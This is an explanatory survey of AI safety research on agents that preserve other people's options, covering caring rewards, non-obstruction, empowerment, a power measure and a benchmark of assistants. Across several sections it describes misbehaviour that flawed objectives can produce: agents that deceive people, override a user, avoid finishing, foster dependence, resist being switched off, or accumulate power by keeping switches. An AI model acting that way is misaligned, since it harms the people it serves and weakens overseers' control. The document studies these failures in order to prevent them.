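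Too high a coefficient can also lower the agents' average reward. In a version where the agents take turns, a first agent with a very high coefficient carried extra materials to the factory for the second. The first agent lost more reward by doing this than the second gained.

#### Replacing the fixed weight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running, so designers don't have to choose it in advance. It also gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. The method accepts any scoring function, so a designer could supply one based on other people's abilities. The guarantee would then be only as good as that score, and a low violation rate wouldn't help the cook with an allergy if the score overlooked allergies.

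Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, replaces the weight with a veto. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is to the people affected, and the agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5. If no action scores that high, it must choose among those with the highest score. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty can have the same effect only if the agent's own rewards have an upper limit and the penalty is large enough. Otherwise, a task with a high enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

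A veto is less flexible than a caring coefficient. An agent with a caring coefficient might spend two steps disinfecting a kitchen but not two hundred. Under a veto, the number of steps makes no difference if leaving the kitchen contaminated scores below 0.5 and disinfecting it scores above 0.5.

### Learning what other people want

The caring reward needs a list of value functions and a probability for each. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could get these by observing people, running simulations or asking many people, but in their own experiments they took both as given. If the list is wrong, an agent may fail to protect people or even harm them while trying to help. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reward to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen, again with an assumed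 list.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, do without such a list. Their agent learns Q-functions for a set of random rewards from its own experience and then uses them to judge someone else's position. It receives an extra reward for an action $a$ that improves that position compared with doing nothing:

$$R_{emp}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{others},a) - Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\Big)$$

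This way of scoring plans has been tested in a grid based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent can also fall into a vat, so it can learn that being trapped in one is bad.

In one layout, a person is trapped in a vat on the agent's way to its goal. An agent with no safety term smashed the vat to take a shortcut, which freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. A penalty for side effects reduced this to 0.3 percent, because the agent avoided breaking vats. Adding the term for other people's positions raised it to 99.8 percent. A safety measure based only on what the agent can't undo may therefore prevent an irreversible action that someone badly needs.

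Tong and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the agent's Q-functions for others because everyone shares the same surroundings. The method therefore scores other people's positions by what the agent could do in them. This works in the vat world, where a vat traps anyone who enters it. It would fail in the peanut test, because an agent without an allergy would never learn from its own experience that traces of peanut can keep someone from cooking.

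### Agents that never finish and people who don't wait

The agent receives the caring reward only when it finishes, which can give it a reason not to finish. Suppose the agent loses one point per step and γ is 0.99. If it works forever, it loses 100 points in total. If the weighted value of what others can do afterwards is −150, it loses about 150 points by finishing at once, so working forever scores better. This can happen even if the agent has harmed nobody, since other people also lose points doing their ordinary tasks.

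Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy is certain to finish if there is no discounting, the agent loses points at every step, and at least one policy is certain to finish. Under those conditions, an agent that works forever loses an unlimited number of points. The proof doesn't cover an agent that earns a reward for each hour it works.

The reward also assumes that everyone else waits until the agent has finished. Alamdari and colleagues think this is a fair approximation for a household robot that works while the residents are out. The assumption doesn't hold for the clinic, where staff use the records all day while the agent edits them. The experiment with two agents and one key removes the assumption by giving the first agent a share of the second's reward at every step. This requires the designer to know what reward the second agent gets from each event and how it will behave.

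*Courteous Anticipation* (2026) studies a continuing series of tasks rather than a single handover. Two robots share a simulated home and keep receiving new tasks, such as clearing a counter or putting food in the fridge. When planning its current task, each robot estimates how the result will affect both robots' later planning costs. Over 100 sequences of 20 tasks, this cut total planning cost by 10.4 percent compared with robots that considered only the current task, and by 4.5 percent compared with robots that considered only their own later tasks. The two robots have similar abilities, so the experiment can't show what happens when one can't do something the other can, such as reach the top shelf.

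People may also respond while a robot is still working. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to simulate someone whose robot sometimes acts without being asked. In one case, the robot has moved a laptop to the sofa, but the person had planned to put it on the desk. The simulated person can correct the robot, go along with what it did or drop the planned step. Responding during the work is closer to ordinary life than waiting for a turn, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A person who leaves the laptop on the sofa may prefer it there or may think moving it isn't worth the effort. The model is instructed to minimize the person's effort, so accepting a change isn't good evidence that the person is happy with it.

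In Balogh's world, which has no final step to postpone, people become thirsty while the agent is busy with its own task, and the agent has to bring each of them water within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the agent must replace it first. Putting off a request in that case does no immediate harm but leaves too little time to bring clean water. The score reflects this, so the veto blocks the delay. In an experiment that combined this world with a speech task, agents with the veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

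Balogh's score is based on the least harm the agent can guarantee through its own later choices. The people in this world can't fetch water themselves, so the score doesn't show what would happen to them if someone switched the agent off. It would also give the agent no reason to leave a tap within their reach, as long as the agent could always bring the water in time.

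## Measures of how much people can still achieve

The caring reward needs a probability for each task that someone might want to do. Other researchers avoid guessing these probabilities by measuring how well people could achieve a wide range of goals, regardless of which goals they actually have. Such a measure doesn't measure whether anyone can return to an earlier state. If a woman loses one way into her storage room but gains another that suits her equally well, it records no loss.

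### Non-obstruction

In 2020, Turner proposed a test called non-obstruction. An AI passes for a set of goals $S$ if switching it on leaves people no worse able to attain any goal in the set:

$$V_P^{\,pol(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \ \ge\ V_P^{\,pol(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S$$

$P$ is a goal, expressed as a payoff for each way things could end. The human policy model, $pol$, is an assumption about what people would do given a goal and their limits, so $pol(P)$ is the plan they would follow if they wanted $P$. $V$ is the payoff they could expect from that plan if the AI follows its policy, $\pi^{AI}$. Turner allows a small margin so that trivial losses don't count, and suggests measuring over a limited period, such as a year. He leaves out goals that any AI would frustrate, such as never having an AI switched on.

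He illustrates the test with a small game in which a person decides whether to switch on an AI. If she leaves it off, she chooses between donuts and dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs anyone who would prefer one of the other two. One that always picks donuts obstructs people who prefer dogs, and one that always picks dogs obstructs people who prefer donuts. An AI with a fixed choice can't pass the test for every goal, because the outcome no longer depends on what the person wants. The AI could pass if it let her choose, because her choice depends on her goal.

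The clinic's agent fails this test if the set of goals includes using the old records system, because the staff would still have that system if they had left the agent off.

The result also depends on how the measure assumes people will act. Turner notes that even an AI trying to turn everything into paperclips might not get in people's way if they were far more intelligent than they are. An AI can also obstruct people by influencing their plans. In another of Turner's examples, a shopper asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes whatever she preferred beforehand. The other shoes are still in the shop, so a measure that assumed she would follow the best possible policy would show no loss.

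Turner doesn't think anyone can write down such a policy model for real people. He offers non-obstruction as a way to think about AI designs, not as something to program. Comparing outcomes with the AI on and off can give strange results. If people were doomed without the AI, an AI that killed them would pass the test. A well-meaning AI would fail if switching it on set off a nuclear bomb through a chain of accidents. Turner accepts these results because the test measures the AI's effects, not its intentions.

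#### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, told Turner that the proposal was useful if the main danger is an AI that maximizes a slightly wrong goal, because such an AI would improve people's prospects on one goal and ruin them on the rest. But Shah didn't find this a good model of the risk, and he thought the analysis was less useful under other models. Turner replied that the definition depends only on the effects of an AI's behaviour, whatever its cause. A simple script that moved the clinic's records would fail the test just as an ambitious AI would, so Turner is right about the definition's scope, but Shah's doubt was about how much the definition helps.

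Shah also wanted an AI that makes people's lives better, not just no worse. He argued that a slow AI that accepts correction would usually do this, because people could keep adjusting it. He pointed to a proof for one simple model of a misaligned AI. Turner answered that the ability to correct an AI doesn't guarantee even non-obstruction, since the AI may act too fast for people to correct it. Shah agreed. The agent that makes 600 edits an hour is too fast for the receptionist, who can check only 30 of them.

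They also agreed that one advantage of designing an AI to have good intentions is that it might behave well in many settings, including some that nobody foresaw. A finding of non-obstruction, by contrast, depends on predicting how the AI and the people around it will interact in a particular setting.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from information theory. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the world is the channel, a sequence of actions $\vec{A}_T$ goes in, and the state $S_T$ comes out $T$ steps later:

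$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} \Big[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid \vec{A}_T, s) \Big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the final state before the person's actions are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference measures how much her actions determine the final state. The maximum is over all the ways she could mix possible actions, and it isn't a prediction of what she will do.

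If a woman can reach any of eight rooms with certainty, her empowerment is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a wardrobe blocks one room, her empowerment falls to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits. If she is in a lift that goes to a random floor whichever button she presses, her empowerment is zero, even though she could end up on many floors.

#### Helping without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants that don't know what a person wants. The assistant's reward is

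$$R = R_{original} + c_{emp}\,\mathcal{E}_{human}$$

where $R_{original}$ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{emp}$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

They first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. They compared this assistant with others that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. The table gives results for 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded a person at the centre of the grid. The step counts leave out failed trials.

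| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the list of possible goals was short and included the person's actual goal. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this deadlock but took a less direct approach.

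Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots, which could override the controls but couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the copilot trained partly on empowerment, compared with 17 percent with the other. They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot's actions made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

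Computing true empowerment would have been too slow for this game, so the researchers tried ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. This measure can be high because outcomes are random rather than controlled, as they are for the passenger in the random lift.

When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and stopped the player from landing, even though the player wanted to. It did this because a hovering craft has many more possible futures than a landed one.

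#### Larger worlds

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, looked for a method that would work in more complicated settings. They measured effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum with the influence that a person's actions have under the policies that the person and the assistant really follow:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

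$I$ is the mutual information between the person's current action $a_t^H$ and a later state $s^+$, which is again a difference in uncertainty. Neural networks estimate it by learning which actions tend to come before which states.

In the grid with two blocks, this method did about as well as the earlier one but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, and the earlier method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game in which an assistant carries ingredients and dishes for a simulated person. The table gives the average scores.

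| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

A poor estimate of someone's options can do a lot of harm. In Cramped Room, the older method was meant to increase the person's influence, but the person scored far higher with an assistant that acted at random. The new method beat the random assistant in all three kitchens, but the tests used only simulated people, and real people may behave differently.

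Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees people at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. Because the guarantee is an average over goals, an assistant could still ruin someone's chance of reaching the one goal she cares about.

A person may also want something that reduces her options. In the paper's example, a family that decides to have a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that only maximized empowerment would have a reason to discourage them from having the child, much as the copilot kept the lander in the air.

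*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies side effects on a bystander, who shares the world with an assistant and its user but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. It measures how much less influence the bystander has under the assistant's learned policy than under a reference policy. An assistant rewarded only for its user's empowerment has no incentive to avoid this loss, so a high score for the user doesn't show that everyone affected can still act.

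### Counting the goals a person can attain

Empowerment counts the outcomes a person could bring about, but it doesn't account for whether she would know how to bring about the one she wanted. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure called power that accounts for this. It reflects how many different goals a person could attain and how reliably.

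A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what she wanted. In the version from 2026, her attainment chance $C^g(s)$ is 1 if the goal is already met, and 0 if events have ended without meeting it. Otherwise it is

$$C^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C^g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ discounts for delay. The average takes in what she would do if $g$ were her goal, what other people would do and what the agent will do. This is close to the reachability used in relative reachability, but a human policy model replaces the maximum over the agent's best policies.

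To combine these chances into one number, Heitzig and Potham set out conditions that a measure of power should satisfy:

- Power should rise with each attainment chance, and adding an unreachable goal should leave it unchanged. With two more technical conditions, this means that power depends on a sum of terms, one for each goal.
- A person should have more power if her chances are concentrated in goals she can attain reliably. Each term must therefore grow faster than the chance itself.
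- Delaying every goal by the same factor should not change which of two situations gives more power. Each term must then be a power of the chance, $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ above 1.
- If two areas of life don't affect each other, a person's power in both together should be the sum of her power in each. Her chance of attaining a goal in both is the product of the two chances, so the measure needs a logarithm to turn products into sums.

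They suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2, which gives

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g(s)^2.$$

The exponent is set to 2 because this puts full control and pure chance at equal distances from zero. A person who can choose freely among four outcomes has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of power. If one outcome is certain whatever she does, she has zero bits. If chance picks one of the four, each attainment chance is 0.25 and her power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.25^2) = -2$ bits. This symmetry is a reason to prefer 2, but other values above 1 also satisfy the conditions.

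#### The blocked storage room

Suppose the woman with the storage room has four possible goals: fetching her suitcase, using the sewing machine she keeps in there, cooking lunch and phoning her daughter. Before the robot moves the wardrobe, her chance of attaining each is 0.9, so her power is

$$\log_2(4 \times 0.9^2) = \log_2 3.24 \approx 1.70 \text{ bits}.$$

With the door blocked, her chances for the suitcase and the sewing machine fall to 0.1. Her power is now

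$$\log_2(2 \times 0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2) = \log_2 1.64 \approx 0.71 \text{ bits}.$$

She has lost about one bit, which is what a person with four certain options would lose if two of them disappeared.

Non-obstruction and power can give different results. Suppose the robot blocks the door but also gives the woman a 0.9 chance at each of three things she could never do before, such as reaching the attic. Her power rises to about 2.03 bits, but the robot would fail the non-obstruction test because she can no longer get her suitcase. A power measure lets gains on some goals offset losses on others, so a designer who wants to protect a particular goal needs a separate limit for it.

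#### Options that people can use

The human policy model lets the measure account for what people know. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that can do task A or task B for someone who wants one of them. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational person can get whichever task she wants, and she has 1 bit of power. If the robot simply does A, she has no choice and 0 bits. If it plans to obey the buttons but doesn't label them, she has to guess, so her chance of getting the task she wants is 0.5 for either task, and her power is −1 bit. By this measure, people can have less power with an undo button they don't understand than with no button.

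Too many options can also reduce power. Suppose a person chooses among $k$ options and picks the one she wants with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 3, four options give her 1.60 bits of power, and 19 give her 2.40, the most she can get from any number of options. A hundred options give her only 1.51 bits, because she will usually pick the wrong one. An agent that maximized empowerment would still prefer to offer all hundred.

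Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a fully rational person, with each outcome as a goal and $\zeta$ set to 1, power is at least as large as empowerment. Power can be smaller than empowerment when people make mistakes, because only power accounts for the mistakes. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) is newer work on the link between the two measures.

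There is little experimental evidence for the power measure. Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. These results show that the reward can produce useful help in a simple world with one person, but not that anyone can estimate the power of real people in a clinic.

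### Asking before acting

An agent that values people's power has two reasons to ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. The order may have been a mistake, and waiting keeps the choice open for longer. The agent also has a reason to obey eventually, because people can't achieve their goals if their orders never take effect. That reason gives it an advantage over the copilot that hovered forever.

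Heitzig and Potham calculate how often such a robot would ask. A person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot acts once she has given the same answer $k$ times in a row, counting the original order. If her answers differ, they start again. Her attainment chance for either goal is

$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k\, p_k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\, q_k}, \qquad p_k = (1-\varepsilon)^k, \qquad q_k = 1 - p_k - \varepsilon^k$$

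Here $p_k$ is the probability that all $k$ answers are right, and $q_k$ is the probability that they differ. The table gives the results of this formula and the one from 2025 for an error rate of 10 percent and a discount of 0.99.

| What the robot requires | Attainment chance, 2026 formula | Attainment chance, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| The order alone | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| The order and one confirmation | **0.964** | 0.984 |
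| The order and two confirmations | 0.958 | **0.988** |
| The order and three confirmations | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The 2025 paper recommended two confirmations and the 2026 paper recommends one, because the earlier formula didn't discount the first round of questions and so understated the downside of asking. The difference between one and two confirmations is tiny under either formula. Most of the benefit comes from asking once, which cuts the chance that the robot eventually does the wrong thing from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

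These figures reflect only the risk of mistakes, because the robot in the calculation gives no weight to the person's later power. If it did, it would ask more often. But a higher error rate doesn't always justify asking more often, because it also makes people more likely to reject an order that was right.

The calculation assumes that each answer is independent of the last. Suppose instead that a person who misreads the question the first time always misreads it again, and that she always confirms a correct order. The confirmation then catches no mistakes, and the delay it adds lowers her attainment chance from 0.891 to 0.882. Someone who approves dozens of requests a day without reading them is closer to this case. A confirmation would protect her better if it gave her new information, such as a list of the files the agent is about to delete.

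### When the model of people is wrong

An error in the human policy model can hide a loss completely. Suppose the robot's model assumes the woman would clear the door with her neighbour's furniture trolley, but she doesn't know the trolley exists. The model then puts her chances for the suitcase and the sewing machine at 0.8 and her power at 1.54 bits, when her real power is 0.71 bits.

Such errors may tend to overestimate what people can achieve, because overestimating raises the agent's score and is easier than helping people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking", and they ask for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Their agent doesn't always choose the action with the highest score. This limits the damage from pushing a flawed measure to its extreme, but it also means the agent will sometimes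 choose an action it rates as harmful.

An accurate model can cause problems too, because it can lead the robot to deceive people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both know what the other will do, one is certain to attain her goal and the other has a one in three chance. If the robot deceives each of them into believing that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, and each has a three in four chance. This outcome scores higher because the robot's way of adding up power across people gives more weight to those who have least. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about each other and what the robot expects them to do.

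#### Missing and duplicated goals

A goal that isn't on the list has no effect on the score. If the robot's list leaves out the suitcase and the sewing machine, blocking the woman's access to the storage room doesn't lower the score.

The measured loss also depends on how finely the list divides goals. Suppose the list replaces "cooking lunch" with ten separate dishes, each with a chance of 0.9. Blocking the storage room then reduces her power from about 3.40 bits to 3.16, a loss of 0.24 bits instead of 0.98. The loss looks smaller only because the list has more lunch goals, since her situation is the same.

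Heitzig and Potham recognize this weakness and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. How much each thing counts then depends on how the agent's model describes the world. If the model distinguishes ten lunches but treats everything in the storage room as one object, the lunches still count for more. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, and updating the weights as the agent learns. This would make the measure more like the caring reward, which also depends on guesses about what people want.

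#### Protecting options by taking one away

A measure of future power can also give an agent reasons to overrule people. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it would end nearly all the others. If the person could otherwise attain the equivalent of 100 goals with certainty and the robot's discount is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only when the chance that she takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

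Few people would object to that result, but an agent could apply similar reasoning to less extreme choices that permanently rule out others, such as giving away one's savings or having a child. The power measure counts these choices as goals, so the agent has some reason to keep them available. How it weighs them against the options they rule out depends on the discount and the list of goals.

Protecting people's power also doesn't limit the agent's own. In another example, a robot opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands over the switches with readable labels at once, because they increase people's power. It keeps the rest, because nobody else can use them and handing them over would only slow it down. People gain power with every box, but the robot gains more. Attainable utility preservation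 would penalize the robot's gains, so a designer might want to use both measures.

### Power that depends on the agent

People's chances of achieving their goals are calculated with any help the agent will give included. This is reasonable while the help lasts, but it lets an agent score well by making people dependent on it.

Suppose the clinic's staff have four goals. If the agent does everything itself, the staff have a 0.9 chance of achieving each goal while it is running and a 0.3 chance if it fails. If it spends part of its time training them, the chances are 0.8 and 0.7.

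| | Power while the agent works | Power if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does everything | 1.70 bits | −1.47 bits |
| Agent trains the staff | 1.36 bits | 0.97 bits |

An agent that assumes it will always be available chooses to do everything itself. Heitzig and Potham propose adding to the agent's model of the world a probability that the agent will stop working, temporarily or permanently, at each step. The agent must then plan for people who may have to manage without it. In a stricter version, the agent also assumes that it may become corrupt and start working to reduce people's power.

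In the clinic, the staff's average chance of reaching their goal is $0.9 - 0.6q$ if the agent does everything and $0.8 - 0.1q$ if it trains them, where $q$ is the probability that the agent fails before they reach their goal. Training gives the staff more power when $q$ exceeds 20 percent. The full objective would favour training at a lower failure rate, because it gives extra weight to situations in which people have very little power.

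Few suppliers would admit to a 20 percent failure rate, but even small risks add up over many steps. An agent with a 1 percent chance of permanent failure at each step has an 18 percent chance of failing within 20 steps and a 63 percent chance within 100. The assumed risk therefore matters most for long-running work, such as billing. It might make little difference for quick tasks unless the designer deliberately exaggerated it.

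In the proposal's model, a failed agent does nothing, so a designer would have to add the cases in which removing the agent also removes access that people need, such as the clinic's only export key. Heitzig and Potham have not tested their proposed remedy, so nobody knows whether an agent trained this way would teach people to manage without it. People's dependence on an agent also gives it reasons to resist being switched off.

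### Tests of language-model assistants

The studies of empowerment and power used grids, games and mathematical examples. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests assistants that people already use, though it measures something simpler. Language models write and check simulated user requests, then grade an assistant's replies on six kinds of behaviour that could support or weaken people's control over their own decisions.

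The assistants gave low to moderate support, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation. An average over the six behaviours would hide that weakness, just as a gain in total power can hide the loss of a particular goal. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions did not consistently support people more. If that still holds, developers can't rely on general progress to improve these behaviours.

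The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, so its rankings may not apply to current assistants. It also measures what an assistant writes, not what people can do afterwards. An assistant might get full marks for encouraging the clinic's staff to learn billing even if they keep leaving all of it to the agent. Someone would have to switch the agent off for a week and watch the staff try to do the billing to find out whether they still could.

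## Combining measures when people's options conflict

Suppose the woman with the storage room takes in a lodger, and the only other place for the wardrobe is in front of his workshop. Wherever the robot leaves it, one of them can't get into a room. The robot can't choose between the two places using only a measure of one person's options. It also needs a rule for how much her loss counts against his.

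### Average, worst case and no credit for gains

The caring reward averages value functions $V$, which may belong to different people, weighted by their probabilities $P(V)$. Alamdari and colleagues compare this average with a worst-case rule and with the version capped at the starting state:

$$\text{Expected value:}\quad \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

$$\text{Worst case:}\quad \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$$

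$$\text{No credit for gains:}\quad \sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state and $s'$ is the state in which the agent finishes.

They tried all three rules in the test with six agents and a doll. Under expected value, the acting agent put the doll near most of the agents. Under the worst-case rule, it chose the spot that minimized the distance to the farthest agent. Under the rule that gave no credit for gains, it left the doll where it was, because moving the doll would have made things worse for the sixth agent.

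To simplify the arithmetic, suppose five people have doors along a straight corridor at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres, and the doll starts at 8 metres. Each person is equally likely to want the doll next and loses a point for every metre they walk to reach it. The table excludes the agent's own effort and shows the best score under each rule in bold.

| Where the agent leaves the doll | Expected value | Worst case | No credit for gains |
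|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | **−2.4** | −8 | −6.8 |
| 5 metres | −3.8 | **−5** | −6.2 |
| 8 metres, where it started | −5.6 | −8 | **−5.6** |

Choosing by expected value saves four people a total of 22 metres of walking and makes the fifth walk 6 metres further. That may be fair once, but a person whose door is far from everyone else's will lose out every time the agent chooses this way.

The worst-case rule protects that person, but it doesn't account for how many others are worse off as a result, or how likely each person is to want the doll. Someone with a one in a million chance of wanting it has as much influence on the result as someone who plays with it every day.

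Giving no credit for gains favours whatever arrangement the agent finds. If the wardrobe already blocks the lodger's workshop when the robot arrives, the robot gets no credit for clearing the doorway.

### A fence that protects Alice and slows Bob

A designer can also give each person a separate caring coefficient. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Alice, Bob and an agent all want to reach the same exit. Each loses a point per step, and Alice loses 20 points if someone walks across her flowers. The agent gives its own points and Bob's a weight of 1.

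If Alice's weight is 0, the agent takes the shortcut through her garden. At 1, it walks around the garden. At 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also keeps Bob out and makes his route longer.

If Bob's detour costs him $d$ points, the fence is worthwhile for the agent when

$$20\,\alpha_{\text{Alice}} > 50 + d.$$

With equal weights, the fence would take at least 50 points in total from the agent and Bob to spare Alice a loss of 20. Alice's weight therefore has to be above 2.5, and higher if Bob's detour is long.

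If the agent got no credit for gains, it would never build the fence. Bob already walks across Alice's flowers at the start, so stopping him would be a gain for Alice and get no credit, while Bob's longer route would count as a loss. The rule would protect Bob's habit just because he had it first. The points don't measure whether he was entitled to the shortcut, which is a moral or legal question.

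Alamdari and colleagues warn that individual weights could make an agent treat people unfairly as easily as fairly. One alternative they discuss is a generalized Gini rule, which gives more weight to whoever is worse off, so no designer has to single out Alice. Another is to let the members of each group vote on what the agent should value for that group. Voting would still overrule many people, given how little people agreed about the best way to recover from an agent's mistakes.

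### Adding up power across a population

Heitzig and Potham combine people's individual power $I_h$, measured in bits, into a single score:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The sum covers every person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how much extra weight the score gives to people with little power. The score ranks situations approximately by average power when $\xi$ is close to zero, and almost entirely by the power of the least powerful person when $\xi$ is very large. A designer can therefore set $\xi$ to get a rule between the expected-value and worst-case rules.

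Take two people with 1 bit each, which is a free choice between two certain outcomes, and set $\xi$ to 1. Then

$$P = -\log_2\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = 0.$$

If one of them falls to 0 bits and the other rises to $x$ bits, the score becomes

$$P = -\log_2\left(1 + 2^{-x}\right),$$

which is below zero however large $x$ is. No gain by the second person can make up for the first person's loss of their last choice.

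The protection also applies to people who have more than one choice left. At $\xi = 1$, if someone loses a full bit, which halves their options, no gain to one equally powerful person can make up for it. Blocking the storage room reduced the woman's power by 0.98 bits, just short of that limit. Before the loss, she had the equivalent of 3.24 goals she could attain with certainty. If the lodger started with the same power, he would need the equivalent of about 133 such goals for the score to recover.

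#### The conditions behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that mostly come from welfare economics:

- The score depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and it rises with each person's power.
- Anyone with the same power in two situations makes no difference to which one ranks higher. Together with the previous condition, this means that the score depends on a sum with one term per person.
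- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. Each person's term must therefore approach zero as their power grows.
- Discounting everyone's chances of attaining their goals by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. In bits, the discount subtracts the same amount from everyone, and only linear and exponential terms keep the ranking the same under that change.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the score. Alternatively, some losses to one person can't be made up by any gain to an equally powerful other. Either version leaves only the term $-2^{-\xi I_h}$.
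- For a single person, power adds up across independent areas of life, as in the individual measure, which again gives a logarithm.

The condition about unlimited power excludes linear and growing exponential terms even without the explicit preference for equality, because those terms would rise forever instead of approaching zero. Critics who find the protection too strong would therefore have to reject one of the earlier conditions as well as the preference for equality. Without the condition about unlimited power, the score could be a plain sum of bits, in which one person's gain of a bit makes up for another's loss of a bit.

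#### Is the protection too strong?

In their earlier version, Heitzig and Potham compare protecting a person's last remaining choice to minimal individual rights, the idea that a few decisions belong to each person no matter how much others would gain by overriding them. They concede that such a strong aversion to inequality might seem extreme.

The formula can also help when an agent overestimates how much its plan will benefit people. It limits how much credit the agent can earn for a gain to any one person, whereas under a plain sum of bits the credit keeps growing with the imagined gain. An agent that exaggerates the benefits to a powerful user would therefore find it harder to justify harming someone else.

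The formula also generally favours sharing resources equally, except when small shares are nearly useless. If two people each need a full train fare to go anywhere, giving each half a fare leaves both at home, so the agent would give one person the whole fare.

But the protection can prevent reasonable trades. The woman may rarely use her storage room, while the lodger earns his living in the workshop. The score weights all listed goals equally, so it doesn't reflect that his loss would be worse.

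In other ways the protection is weaker than a right. It protects someone only against people who already have at least as much power as they do. If the lodger has no choices and the woman has 1 bit, the agent can raise the score by taking away her last choice, as long as the lodger ends up with more than 1 bit. A right would normally protect her against him too.

The protection also depends on how many people gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, gains by $k$ other people can't make up for one person's fall to zero when

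$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

At $\xi = 1$, this guarantee covers gains by only one other person. If three people have 1 bit each, taking away one person's last choice counts as worthwhile if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. The guarantee needs a $\xi$ of about 5 to cover gains by 30 others, about 20 for a million, and about 33 for everyone on Earth. At such high values, the agent would give little weight to anyone but the least powerful.

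Even where the guarantee applies, the remaining penalty can be tiny. In the two-person example, if the second person rises to 10 bits, the score is −0.0014, just below the original zero. Heitzig and Potham's agent doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, so it might take away the first person's last choice nearly as often as it leaves things alone.

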